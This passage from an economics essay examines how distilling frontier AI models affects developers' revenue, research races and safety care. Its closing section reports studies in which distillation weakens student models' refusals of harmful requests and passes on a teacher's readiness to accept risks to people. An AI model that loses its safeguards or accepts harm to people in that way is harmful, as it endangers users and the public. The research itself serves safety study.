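The four developers' share of spending fell less than their share of tokens, because their tokens cost more. Taboga cites average prices on OpenRouter in mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. He calls this a sixfold difference, but it is about eightfold. If the eightfold ratio still held in 2026 and all the other models were open, the four developers' share of spending would have fallen from about 93% in January to 71% in July. This estimate is rough, because prices have changed and some of the other models are closed or free.

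Even so, customers were moving a lot of work to cheaper models. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But the four developers' volume nearly tripled in those six months, and Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Most of the cheap models' growth on OpenRouter therefore came from new work or from growth the leaders might otherwise have had, rather than from work the leaders were already doing.

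OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the leaders' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. The data also leave out companies that download an open model and run it on their own computers, and a leader could lose these companies' business without any record of the loss.

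Another measure is the number of published adaptations of open models. According to Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. But Qwen mostly took share from other open models, and the count doesn't show how much the adaptations are used or whether their users would otherwise have paid for Claude or GPT. Companies' financial accounts cover all sales but don't show which customers left or where they went.

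### How long a new model earns a premium

Leading models on OpenRouter lose revenue share quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 model versions that were among the top tenth in ability when they launched. They measured from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt each model. Twelve weeks later the typical version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue, and after a year it kept about 4% of its starting share.

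Newer models from rival developers accounted for roughly four-fifths of the loss, and the developer's own newer models for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the same company. Price changes accounted for almost none of it.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown much faster than the leading developers' total sales. If it had grown only as fast as those sales, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

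Such a short life makes it hard to recover development costs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a 60% margin, a version needs to reach an annual sales rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost soon after launch. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, that is roughly $220 million to $260 million a month. Some of the investment keeps its value, because the data and methods behind one version also help with the next. The developer's lead in ability over rivals shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than a single version loses its share.

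The twelve-week figure combines versions launched between March 2024 and April 2026, so it shows that the premium is short but not that it is getting shorter. Zhang and colleagues also find that customers' choices depended somewhat less on ability after May 2025. In their model, that would make versions lose share more slowly if rivals kept improving at the same pace.

### The case that models become commodities

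Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that little of the value AI creates will stay with the companies that train the models. A business that buys tokens can change supplier by changing a setting, whereas Facebook's users stay because their friends are there. Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, because customers can switch to a slightly worse model at a much lower price. MiniMax charged $1.15 per million output tokens for M2.5 when Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaders also can't stop investing and collect their profits, because their competitors would catch up.

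Their suppliers are in a much stronger position. In 2025, AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 production lines, which are among the most advanced in the world, and they are forecast to use 60% in 2026. Companies that reorganise their work around AI also take some of the profit, because in most jobs a better model adds little. For example, a tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it still has to justify each decision legally and defend it on appeal.

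Anthropic's accounts are consistent with the part of this argument about suppliers. Its short-term computing contracts alone cost 29% of its third-quarter revenue, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. But a chip shortage would increase chip makers' revenue even if nobody could copy a model.

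Customers have reasons to look for cheaper models. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes not from subscriptions but from customers who pay by the token (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)), and these customers can switch to another developer relatively easily. Yet Anthropic's sales more than tripled in six months while much cheaper models were available, which suggests that customers do not consider the models interchangeable.

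### The case that the newest model keeps its premium

A small difference in reliability can be worth a lot of money on a long task. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps and another in 2%. On a task of 50 steps, the first finishes without a serious mistake 61% of the time and the second only 36%. If the better model costs $5 per task, the cheaper one $2, and each failure takes $100 of an engineer's time to fix, the average total cost is about $44 with the better model and $66 with the cheaper one. On a one-step task where a mistake costs $1 to fix, the better model's reliability saves only one cent on average, so the cheaper model costs less overall unless the price difference is less than a cent.

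Customers would then use leading models for difficult work and cheap ones for the rest. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found this pattern. It also found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that closed developers can still charge high prices for important work. But this comparison understates how sensitive customers are to price, because more expensive models are usually better. After adjusting for ability, Zhang and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with a share about 7% higher. They think even this estimate may be too low, because if customers responded so weakly to price, sellers could earn more by charging more.

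Company results also support the case for a premium. OpenAI's growth recovered when demand for its newer models and business products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million in the past year.

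But the premium may not last long for any one model. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks, compared with about seven months in role-play, and in translation it doesn't decline at all. This is surprising if customers pay for reliability on hard tasks, because the best model should then do especially well in programming. Programmers seem willing to pay for the best model, but they also leave soonest when a better one arrives, so a developer has to keep releasing better models to keep the premium.

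The two cases are compatible if they describe different parts of the market. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which closed models, like luxury cars, are profitable but bought by a minority, while open models do most of the routine work. Distillation helps open models by reducing the cost of matching the previous generation's ability to a few million dollars. The leaders could still charge premium prices but lose money if they had built data centres for mass-market customers who chose open models instead.

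### What protects the leaders now

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, which includes the model but also the software that runs it, connections to their own data, enough computing capacity, and a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. A copier gets none of these other things by training on a leader's answers. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. A bank or hospital may also refuse to send its data to a Chinese company, although it could run an open model on its own machines instead.

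Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex make switching harder because companies build them into their daily work. Customers also learn how a particular model behaves and where it fails. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that this experience can keep a customer with its first supplier even after a competitor appears. A developer may then charge a low price at first so that customers gain this experience, and earn the money back later. Price cuts can therefore be an attempt to lock customers in, not only a response to cheap copies. The protection is weaker if customers can apply what they have learned to another company's model.

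Customers on OpenRouter still switch models fairly quickly, with half of the eventual response to a new model arriving within about five and a half weeks. Offering the best model protects a developer there more than customers' habits do. Large companies that have tested a model thoroughly for their own systems probably switch more slowly.

The stock market's reaction to K3 suggests which companies investors considered vulnerable. Shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35% between 15 and 17 July, and MiniMax's fell by 17%. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI models, also lost little. Taboga doesn't attribute these falls to K3 alone, because other news moved prices that week and the futures trade in thin markets. But they fit his view that a strong new open model most threatens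 other developers that have little else to sell.

### Can the data show an effect of copying?

Prices have fallen and customers have moved to cheaper models, but the data don't show how much of either change is due to copying. When Zhang and colleagues attribute most of a version's decline to newer rivals, they count OpenAI's gains at Anthropic's expense the same way as Moonshot's. They also treat each rival's ability as given, so their model would fit equally well whether the rival copied that ability or developed it alone.

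New models arrive too often for a clean comparison between periods with more and less copying. If copying had been doing serious damage, for example, Anthropic's models should have kept their share for longer after the company strengthened its defences in the summer of 2026. But a leading version faces more than one comparable rival release every two weeks, which makes such a change hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that an established version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after such a release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one nearby. Since these comparisons can barely detect the effect of a rival's release, they have little chance of isolating the part of that rival's ability that came from copied answers.

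## Does cheap copying make developers race harder or ease off?

A company that loses money to copiers won't necessarily do less research. It decides how much to spend by comparing what it would earn with and without a new product, and copying can reduce both. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between them. Suppose a leader expects to earn $10 billion with a new model and $9 billion if it keeps selling its old one, while a struggling rival expects $3 billion with a new model and nothing without it. The new model is worth three times as much to the rival. Economists call the leader's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because most of its earnings from the new model would only replace earnings from the old one.

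### Racing and waiting

Firms in a race also have to consider what happens if a rival succeeds first. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms that could develop the same innovation, where the loser could later license or imitate it. The loser may then gain from the winner's discovery, so standard conclusions about research races may not hold.

Suppose, for example, that two developers are racing to build a new kind of model. The first to build it earns $10 billion, and the other earns nothing. Even if development costs $2 billion, each would much rather be first. Now suppose the loser can train on the winner's outputs, so that the winner earns $6 billion and the loser $4.5 billion. If development costs $1 billion, the winner keeps $5 billion, so winning is still slightly better. If it costs $2 billion, the winner keeps only $4 billion, which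 is less than the loser earns. Each developer would still build the model if it knew that nobody else would, but it prefers to let the other one pay. Economists call this a waiting game, or a war of attrition.

Copying can therefore slow research that is still profitable. In the example, both developers hesitate even though the winner makes $4 billion after all its costs.

Katz and Shapiro also found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. One explanation is that a leader loses its advantage if everyone can copy its breakthrough, while a weaker firm has no such advantage to lose. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, loosely fits the pattern because it was a major step by a leading developer, and OpenAI made it harder to imitate by hiding the reasoning traces from customers.

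Cheap copying also weakens a protection that Gilbert describes for firms without patents. If two sellers of the same technology would push the price down to cost, a second firm can't recover its research spending, so it stays out and the first firm keeps the market. This protection lasts only while the second firm has to pay for its own research. A follower that already owns chips and a base model may spend a few million dollars on a leader's answers even if it expects thin profits.

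### A race with uncertain research

In the example above, a developer that pays for the research is certain to get the model. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) analyses the more realistic case in which spending only improves a firm's chances. Each firm pays for research every year until somebody succeeds, and a firm that spends more has a higher success rate h. At h = 0.5, a firm working alone would succeed after two years on average.

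Lee and Wilde's loser gets nothing. To include copying, let W be the winner's payoff and L the loser's, and let b be the yearly profit that each firm earns from its current model until a new one arrives. Research at rate h costs kh²/2 a year, so each further increase in speed costs more than the one before. If the rival's success rate is a and the interest rate is r, the race is worth

V = (hW + aL + b − kh²/2) / (h + a + r)

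to the firm. The top line is what it can expect to gain in a year, net of research. Dividing by h + a + r allows for the chance that the race ends, at rate h + a, and for interest. The firm picks the h that makes V largest. Two identical firms end up choosing the same rate, and putting a = h into the condition for the maximum gives

1.5kh² + (kr + L − W)h + (b − Wr) = 0

The table gives the solution for k = 100 and r = 0.1. Money is in units of $100 million, so W = 100 means $10 billion.

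| Case | W | L | b | Success rate h | Average wait for the new model | Research per firm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 9 months | $2.4 billion |
| Winner earns less, loser still gets nothing | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 14 months | $910 million |
| Copying | 60 | 45 | 0 | 0.22 | 28 months | $240 million |
| Copying, with profit from current models | 60 | 45 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 years | $50 million |

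Copying slows this race in two ways that matter about equally here. It cuts the winner's payoff from $10 billion to $6 billion, which lowers the success rate from 0.70 to 0.43. It also gives the loser $4.5 billion, which lowers the rate further, to 0.22.

Profit from current models slows firms further, because a new model ends that profit. With $500 million a year in such profit, each firm chooses a rate of only 0.10. If copiers eliminate that profit, the rate rises to 0.22. This is the best argument that copying makes developers race harder, because a company that no longer profits from its old model has more reason to develop a new one.

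But the argument covers only the damage to current models. If nobody could copy either generation, firms earning $500 million a year would choose a rate of 0.65, about three times the 0.22 they choose when both can be copied. Copying would speed up the race in this example only if developers expected copiers to take the profit from today's models but not from the next ones, perhaps because they trust new defences. Even then, the rate would rise only from 0.65 to 0.70.

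Copying also changes how developers respond to rivals. Lee and Wilde found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals, and the example gives the same result when nobody can copy. A single firm would choose a rate of 0.36, and a competitor raises that to 0.70. With copying, a firm that has no rival in research but earns only $6 billion because of copiers would choose 0.26, and a competitor lowers that to 0.22. A faster rival gives a firm reason to speed up if W − L, the advantage of winning over losing, is greater than kh, the cost of a small increase in speed. This holds without copying, when the advantage is 100 and the cost is 70. With copying, the advantage falls to 15 and the cost is 22, so the firm has reason to save money and wait for the rival's results.

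These numbers are invented. Other numbers would alter the size of the changes but not their direction, because effort in this kind of race always rises with W and falls with L and b.

### Developers that are level

The last two rows of the table illustrate what economists call the escape-competition effect. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms compete away much of each other's profit, so they have a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up only brings it back to that competition.

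The escape-competition effect sounds like a prediction that copying speeds up research, but the model treats competition and copying separately. Suppose a follower can catch up for free at a yearly rate c by copying. Let π be the leader's profit and Δ the intensity of competition, which is 1 if level firms earn nothing and ½ if they collude perfectly. When the interest rate is zero, each level firm chooses the success rate

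n₀ = √(c² + 2Δπ) − c

More competition raises this rate because firms that are level earn less profit. Faster copying lowers it because a lead doesn't last as long. The table applies the model's formulas, assuming that firms compete fully (Δ = 1) and that an innovation lets the leader keep half its revenue as profit (π = 0.5).

| Copying rate c | Success rate of each level firm | Follower's success rate from its own research | Share of time the firms are level | Advances of the frontier per year |
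|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 94% | 0.23 |

Copying makes firms do less research, both when they are tied and when they are behind. But it also means they are tied more often, which is when they do the most research. Up to a point, the second effect is larger and the frontier advances faster. Beyond that point, leads are too short to be worth much, and progress slows.

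The model exaggerates the benefit of copying, because its leader never innovates. If the leader moves further ahead, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the leader gains nothing from a second step. Leading AI developers clearly do keep innovating. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) uses a model in which leaders can build larger leads. A little imitation still usually raised growth in that model, except in some cases where competition was already close to its maximum, but very easy imitation always lowered it. We can't use either model to judge whether a lag of three to ten months between AI developers is too short, because the best rate of copying depends on how much research costs and how large each advance is.

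The 2005 paper also analyses data from 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measures innovation by patents and how often later patents cite them. Innovation rose with competition until competition reached about the level of the typical industry, then fell. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer in technology, as the theory predicts. To check whether competition was the cause, Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authorities, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation. However, they measured competition by low profit margins, which can occur without any copying. The data therefore support the idea that firms innovate to escape competition, but don't show how firms respond to imitation.

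Copying might also intensify a race by keeping followers in it. When research builds on experience and involves little luck, a firm that falls too far behind may give up, as Gilbert explains, and the leader can then relax. A developer that can use distillation to close most of a gap has less reason to drop out. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied a two-stage race where luck does matter. The leader did more research than the follower, and both worked harder if the follower caught up.

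In their race, though, the winner gets a prize, and a follower catches up by completing the first stage itself. A follower that copies the first stage may also copy the second. So whether copying restarts the race or ends it depends on what followers do with the money they save. Moonshot and DeepSeek have spent some of their savings on new network designs, so they are doing more than waiting for the next American release.

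### More developers, and governments

Frontier AI has more than two developers. If there were five identical firms and the payoffs stayed the same, each would choose a success rate of 0.89 without copying, compared with 0.70 when there are two firms. With copying, each would choose 0.18 instead of 0.22, because any of four others might develop the model first. The new model would still arrive sooner, after 13 months on average instead of 28, because the five firms' combined success rate would be higher. Every developer can therefore ease off while the field as a whole speeds up. In reality, five firms would also have to share the market, which would reduce both W and L.

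Governments can change the race more than an extra competitor does, because they care about things other than sales. Suppose copying has reduced the winner's payoff to $6 billion and raised the loser's to $4.5 billion. If a government then adds $4 billion in contracts and subsidies for whichever developer is first, the success rate rises from 0.22 to 0.45. If it instead lowers the loser's payoff by $4 billion, for example by withdrawing support from a developer that falls behind, the rate rises to 0.40. Either policy restores much of the effort lost to copying.

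How much copying reduces a government's own reasons to race depends on what it wants from the lead. A rival country can't copy the prestige of being first, but it can gain at least part of a military or economic advantage if its developers can train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. A government that wants such an advantage may lose interest in a lead it can't keep, or it may try to keep the lead by blocking the copying. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends trade restrictions and sanctions against the companies involved. It warns that distillation could weaken the commercial incentives for frontier investment and erode America's technological advantage. Weaker incentives would slow American developers down, but fear of losing the national lead could bring them public money and political pressure to go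 faster.

### Leads that compound

So far a lead has been worth a fixed amount. It would be worth much more if it grew by itself, for example because a developer with the best model could use it to do AI research and so build the next one faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studies when an early lead grows in this way and when it fades. The model compares two economic blocs rather than two companies. Leaving out temporary head starts and limits on hardware, it has two equations, where x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses it:

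Yearly change in x = λₓx + βz

Yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, as rivals learn, imitate and invest. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, by providing experience and data, and ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. If both gaps close by themselves, the lead can still grow when

βρ > λₓλ_z

The speed of copying can decide whether the leader pulls further ahead or its lead fades. With λ_z = −0.2 and both β and ρ at 0.2, βρ is 0.04. If λₓ = −0.14, a quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else were going on. But λₓλ_z is then 0.028, which is less than βρ, so the leader pulls further ahead. If imitation is faster and λₓ = −0.3, the quality gap alone would halve in a little over two years. In that case λₓλ_z is 0.06, which is greater than βρ, so the lead fades.

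Once AI can do AI research, λₓ could become positive, so that a lead in quality grows even without wider use. Sytsma sets the upper limit of λₓ at 0.5, at which a lead in quality alone would double every 17 months. He assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of its AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lead after rivals have learned what they can. Distillation is one of the things that would change that last fraction. If only a tenth remained, λₓ would be about 0.2 and the lead would take over three years to double.

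Nobody has measured most of these values, so Sytsma's simulations cover wide ranges of them. Leads fade in some simulations and compound in others. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers completely. It is more useful for seeing which forces matter than for predicting what will happen.

Developers' beliefs about compounding may affect the race as much as whether compounding really happens. A developer that expects the winner's lead to keep growing permanently will see little value in coming second, whatever it could copy in the meantime. In the two-firm example, a payoff of $20 billion for the winner and nothing for the loser would raise the success rate to 1.36, almost twice the highest rate in the earlier table. Cheap copying counters this fear by giving the loser a way to catch up, but only as long as the leader sells access to the models that matter.

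### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A developer can stop rivals from training on its best model by not selling it, and economic theory gives some support for doing so. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) found that when legal protection is weak, firms protect large inventions mainly through secrecy, while nobody imitates the small ones. *Imitation, Patent Protection and Welfare* (Mukherjee and Pennings, 2003) showed that an innovator may also postpone using a technology so that a copier has too little time left to recover its costs.

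Their argument applies to the model in the earlier example, which sells for 12 months before it is obsolete and earns $400 million a month until a rival matches it. Suppose a copy appears as soon as the model goes on sale, and both sellers then earn $50 million a month. If copying costs $300 million, the copier needs six months of sales to recover that. The leader can therefore delay the release until only six months of sales remain, and nobody will copy the model. The leader then earns $2.4 billion, compared with $600 million if it releases the model at once and a rival copies it.

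Waiting is worthwhile for the leader only when copying costs between $75 million and $600 million. Above that range, copying is never profitable, so the leader can release immediately. Below it, the leader would have to wait more than ten and a half months, and the few remaining weeks of sales would earn it less than sharing the market for the whole year. The text used for distillation costs only a few million dollars, which looks too little for this strategy to work. The total cost may be high enough if the copier also has to buy chips and train a base model, but the companies accused of copying already have both.

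Mukherjee and Pennings did not consider that an AI developer can use a model internally while keeping it from customers. The developer can have it write code, run experiments or generate training data for the next model. It can also distil the model into a smaller one and sell that, as Google does with its Flash models, so that outsiders can copy only the smaller model. Withholding the larger model sacrifices revenue, $400 million a month in the example, but this is worthwhile if an extra month's lead in research is worth more, which is most likely when leads compound. A shortage of chips reduces the cost of withholding, since computers that don't serve customers can run experiments.

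The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, but this isn't evidence that they are holding the stronger ones back to prevent copying. Developers need time to test a model before release, a very large model may be too expensive to offer to the public, and governments can intervene, as happened with Fable 5.

If withholding AI models became common, it would undo much of copying's effect on the race. The winner would keep more of the benefit and the loser would get less, so W − L would grow again and developers would have more reason to hurry. Rivals would also know less about how far ahead the leader is. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms adjust their effort when one of them catches up, but a developer can't respond to progress it can't see. It might give up too early or keep racing against a lead that doesn't exist. In Sytsma's model, withholding would also disable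 the force that does most to stop leads from compounding, and would do so for the AI models best able to speed up research.

Customers would lose as well. According to *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025), when legal protection is ineffective, slowing the spread of ideas to extend an innovator's lead leaves society worse off. Restricting a model to its developer's own researchers is an extreme case of slowing that spread.

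### What spending and release dates show

DeepSeek's R1 convinced many people in January 2025 that followers could catch up cheaply. Investment still rose very quickly after that, as Nvidia's sales and Anthropic's computing commitments show. It would probably have slowed if fear of copying had made the leaders ease off.

Releases have also come faster. Leaving out its small models, Anthropic released a new version of Claude about every four months in 2024, then every 8 to 12 weeks between Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. Shorter gaps don't necessarily mean faster research, though, because a developer can spread the same improvement over more versions. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4o and several other models in between.

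These trends count against the simplest prediction, that cheap copying would stop the leaders from investing. They don't show that copying increased investment, because the market was growing at the same time. Suppose customers want more AI, and both payoffs in the two-firm race with copying double, to $12 billion for the winner and $9 billion for the loser. Each firm's research spending rises from $240 million to $640 million a year. Copying still holds spending down, because each firm would have spent $9.3 billion if the winner could have kept the whole $20 billion. But an observer who saw only that spending had nearly tripled might conclude that copying does no harm to research, or even encourages it.

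The spending figures also include chips that developers buy to serve customers rather than to do research, so a company with rapidly growing sales will buy more even if it does no research. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. That is closer to what the theory is about, but a cumulative total doesn't show whether spending sped up or slowed down after rivals began to copy. Long-term contracts are also weak evidence about the present, because a developer that signed one before it knew how much copying would cost it still has to pay.

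The two-month pause in Chinese releases after Anthropic strengthened its defences is closer to a test. If copying encourages followers to wait for the leaders' results, making copying harder should push them to do more of their own research. The release of K3.1 Pro, which ended the pause, fits this prediction, but Moonshot may instead have got around the new defences, or the model may have been due in October anyway.

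What the leaders research might show the effect of copying better than how much they spend. A developer that worries about copying should move money from abilities that customers can see in a model's answers to work that the answers don't reveal, such as cheaper ways to run a model or tools for its own researchers. The leading companies don't publish research budgets by project, so outsiders can't check whether they have done this.

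## Does cheap copying make developers less careful?

A developer that loses money to copiers may do less research and still take too little care with it. Care here means whatever a developer gives up to make a model less likely to do harm, such as weeks of testing, computation spent training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or sales lost by holding a model back. The previous calculations covered speed but not care. A company that slows its research might use the extra time for testing, or it might cut the testing budget along with everything else.

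### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions lower a team's score, which is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

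Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. A leader can afford more care when it is further ahead, or when its rival minds losing less.

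Copying reduces both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e). A follower that trains on the leader's outputs gets closer to the leader, but it also has less to fear from losing, because it can later copy part of what the winner built. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If copying halves the lead, safety falls to 0.375 when enmity drops to 0.4, but rises to 0.75 when enmity drops to 0.2. So copying makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

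Copying also lets more teams compete. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), and the average risk of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is no larger than e. The table applies this formula to invented values that make the risks high, so only the differences between rows matter.

| Case | Range of capability µ | Enmity e | Teams | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 75% |
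| Copying halves the range of capability | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 88% |
| Copying also halves enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 75% |
| A third team joins | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 81% |
| Enmity falls further | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk in the first row would then be 63%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 78%, slightly higher than when every team knows everyone's. So a developer doesn't necessarily make the race safer by hiding its best model from copiers.

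Copying doesn't make losing less harmful if the winner keeps the decisive model for its own use, but copying earlier models will already have brought the losers close to the winner. The race would then combine a small gap between developers (Δ) with a large harm from losing (e), which is the most dangerous case.

### Release now or test first

Developers can also be careless by releasing a finished model too soon. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms, each with a new AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release its system immediately, or test it for one period and release it in the next. If a released system proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. If a firm releases a safe system early and its rival follows, the early firm keeps a share k of the later market, where k is more than half. The correlation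 ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two systems' flaws are.

If tests find every flaw, the only reason to release early is to get ahead of the rival. When both periods count equally, this head start is worth

Gain = (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

as a fraction of what a safe system earns in one period with the market to itself. The first two terms multiply to give the probability that both systems are safe. A head start is useful only in that case, because otherwise the firm has no product or no competitor. The more alike the flaws, the more likely it is that both systems are safe together.

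Suppose a safe system can earn $1 billion per period, an unsafe one costs its developer $1 billion, and a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early alone then loses $100 million on average in the first period, and if two firms release early together, each loses $50 million on average. Both firms release early if the head start is worth more than $100 million, and both wait if it is worth less than $50 million. If it is worth between $50 million and $100 million, each firm does what it expects the other to do.

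| Case | Early firm's later share k | Correlation ρ | Value of the head start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 75% | 0.3 | $69 million | Depends on expectations |
| Copying makes flaws more alike | 75% | 0.9 | $106 million | Both release early |
| Copying also reduces the head start | 65% | 0.9 | $64 million | Depends on expectations |
| The head start shrinks further | 60% | 0.9 | $43 million | Both wait |

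In this example, the early firm's share has to fall from 75% to about 66% to cancel the effect of more similar flaws. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models because cheap alternatives reduce the first-mover advantage. They also recommend more variety among AI systems, but the two aims can conflict if the open models are trained on the leaders' outputs.

Real tests miss some flaws, so a firm whose system closely resembles its rival's can learn from what happens when the rival releases first. This gives it a reason to wait. With the costs above, that reason can outweigh the benefits of releasing early once the early firm's later share falls below about 61%. Choi and colleagues call the result "insufficient entry", because the firms would earn more together if both released early. But if an unsafe system could do enough damage to society, it is better for everyone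 that both wait.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also found that a smaller first-mover advantage leads to later releases. If a model's shortfall from perfect quality shrinks by 63% a year and the interest rate is 10%, Qi's formulas imply that a firm without competitors would release after 29 months. Two competitors would release after 3.4 months if the first to release took 75% of the market, and after 8.6 months if it took 60%. However, Qi assumes that quality and safety improve together, whereas extra months of development can make a model more dangerous.

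Neither of these models lets a firm spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does, but only to prevent everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Competing businesses generally spend more on making such a chatbot safe than would maximise their combined profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the value its spending creates. Copying could worsen this underspending if a leader's safety work also improved its rivals' products for free.

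### Do safeguards pass to the student?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a copier that finishes second can also release a dangerous model, so it matters whether the copy learns the original's safeguards along with its skills. The Frontier Model Forum warns that copies keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training", but it gives no data for this. The 2023 copies of ChatGPT did learn to decline requests, but a copier that asks only for mathematics and code would collect few refusals to train on.

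That copier's base model may already refuse harmful requests, but further training can make it refuse fewer of them, even when the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small open models from larger ones on 15,000 ordinary instructions. For each small model, the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where distillation did the most damage.

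| Student | Test | Before training | After distillation | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 32% |

The last column comes from training on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. For Gemma and Qwen, this weakened refusals about as much as distillation did, so the damage came mostly from further training, not the teacher. The distilled students learned from their teachers' full probabilities, which an outside copier can't get. Without the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, the distilled Gemma student's figure rose only to 19%, but a company building a chat assistant has good reason to train with those markers.

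Other kinds of caution can pass to a student model through answers that have nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a 32B Qwen model to accept risks to people when pursuing a goal, and another to avoid them. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions, and used only the correct answers to train smaller students. They then had the students make simulated business decisions in which the profitable option carried a stated risk of harming someone.

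A 7B Qwen student chose the safer option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the reckless one. For Granite, an 8B model from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%. Much of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have continued the text differently. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The effect remained when another model rewrote the answers.

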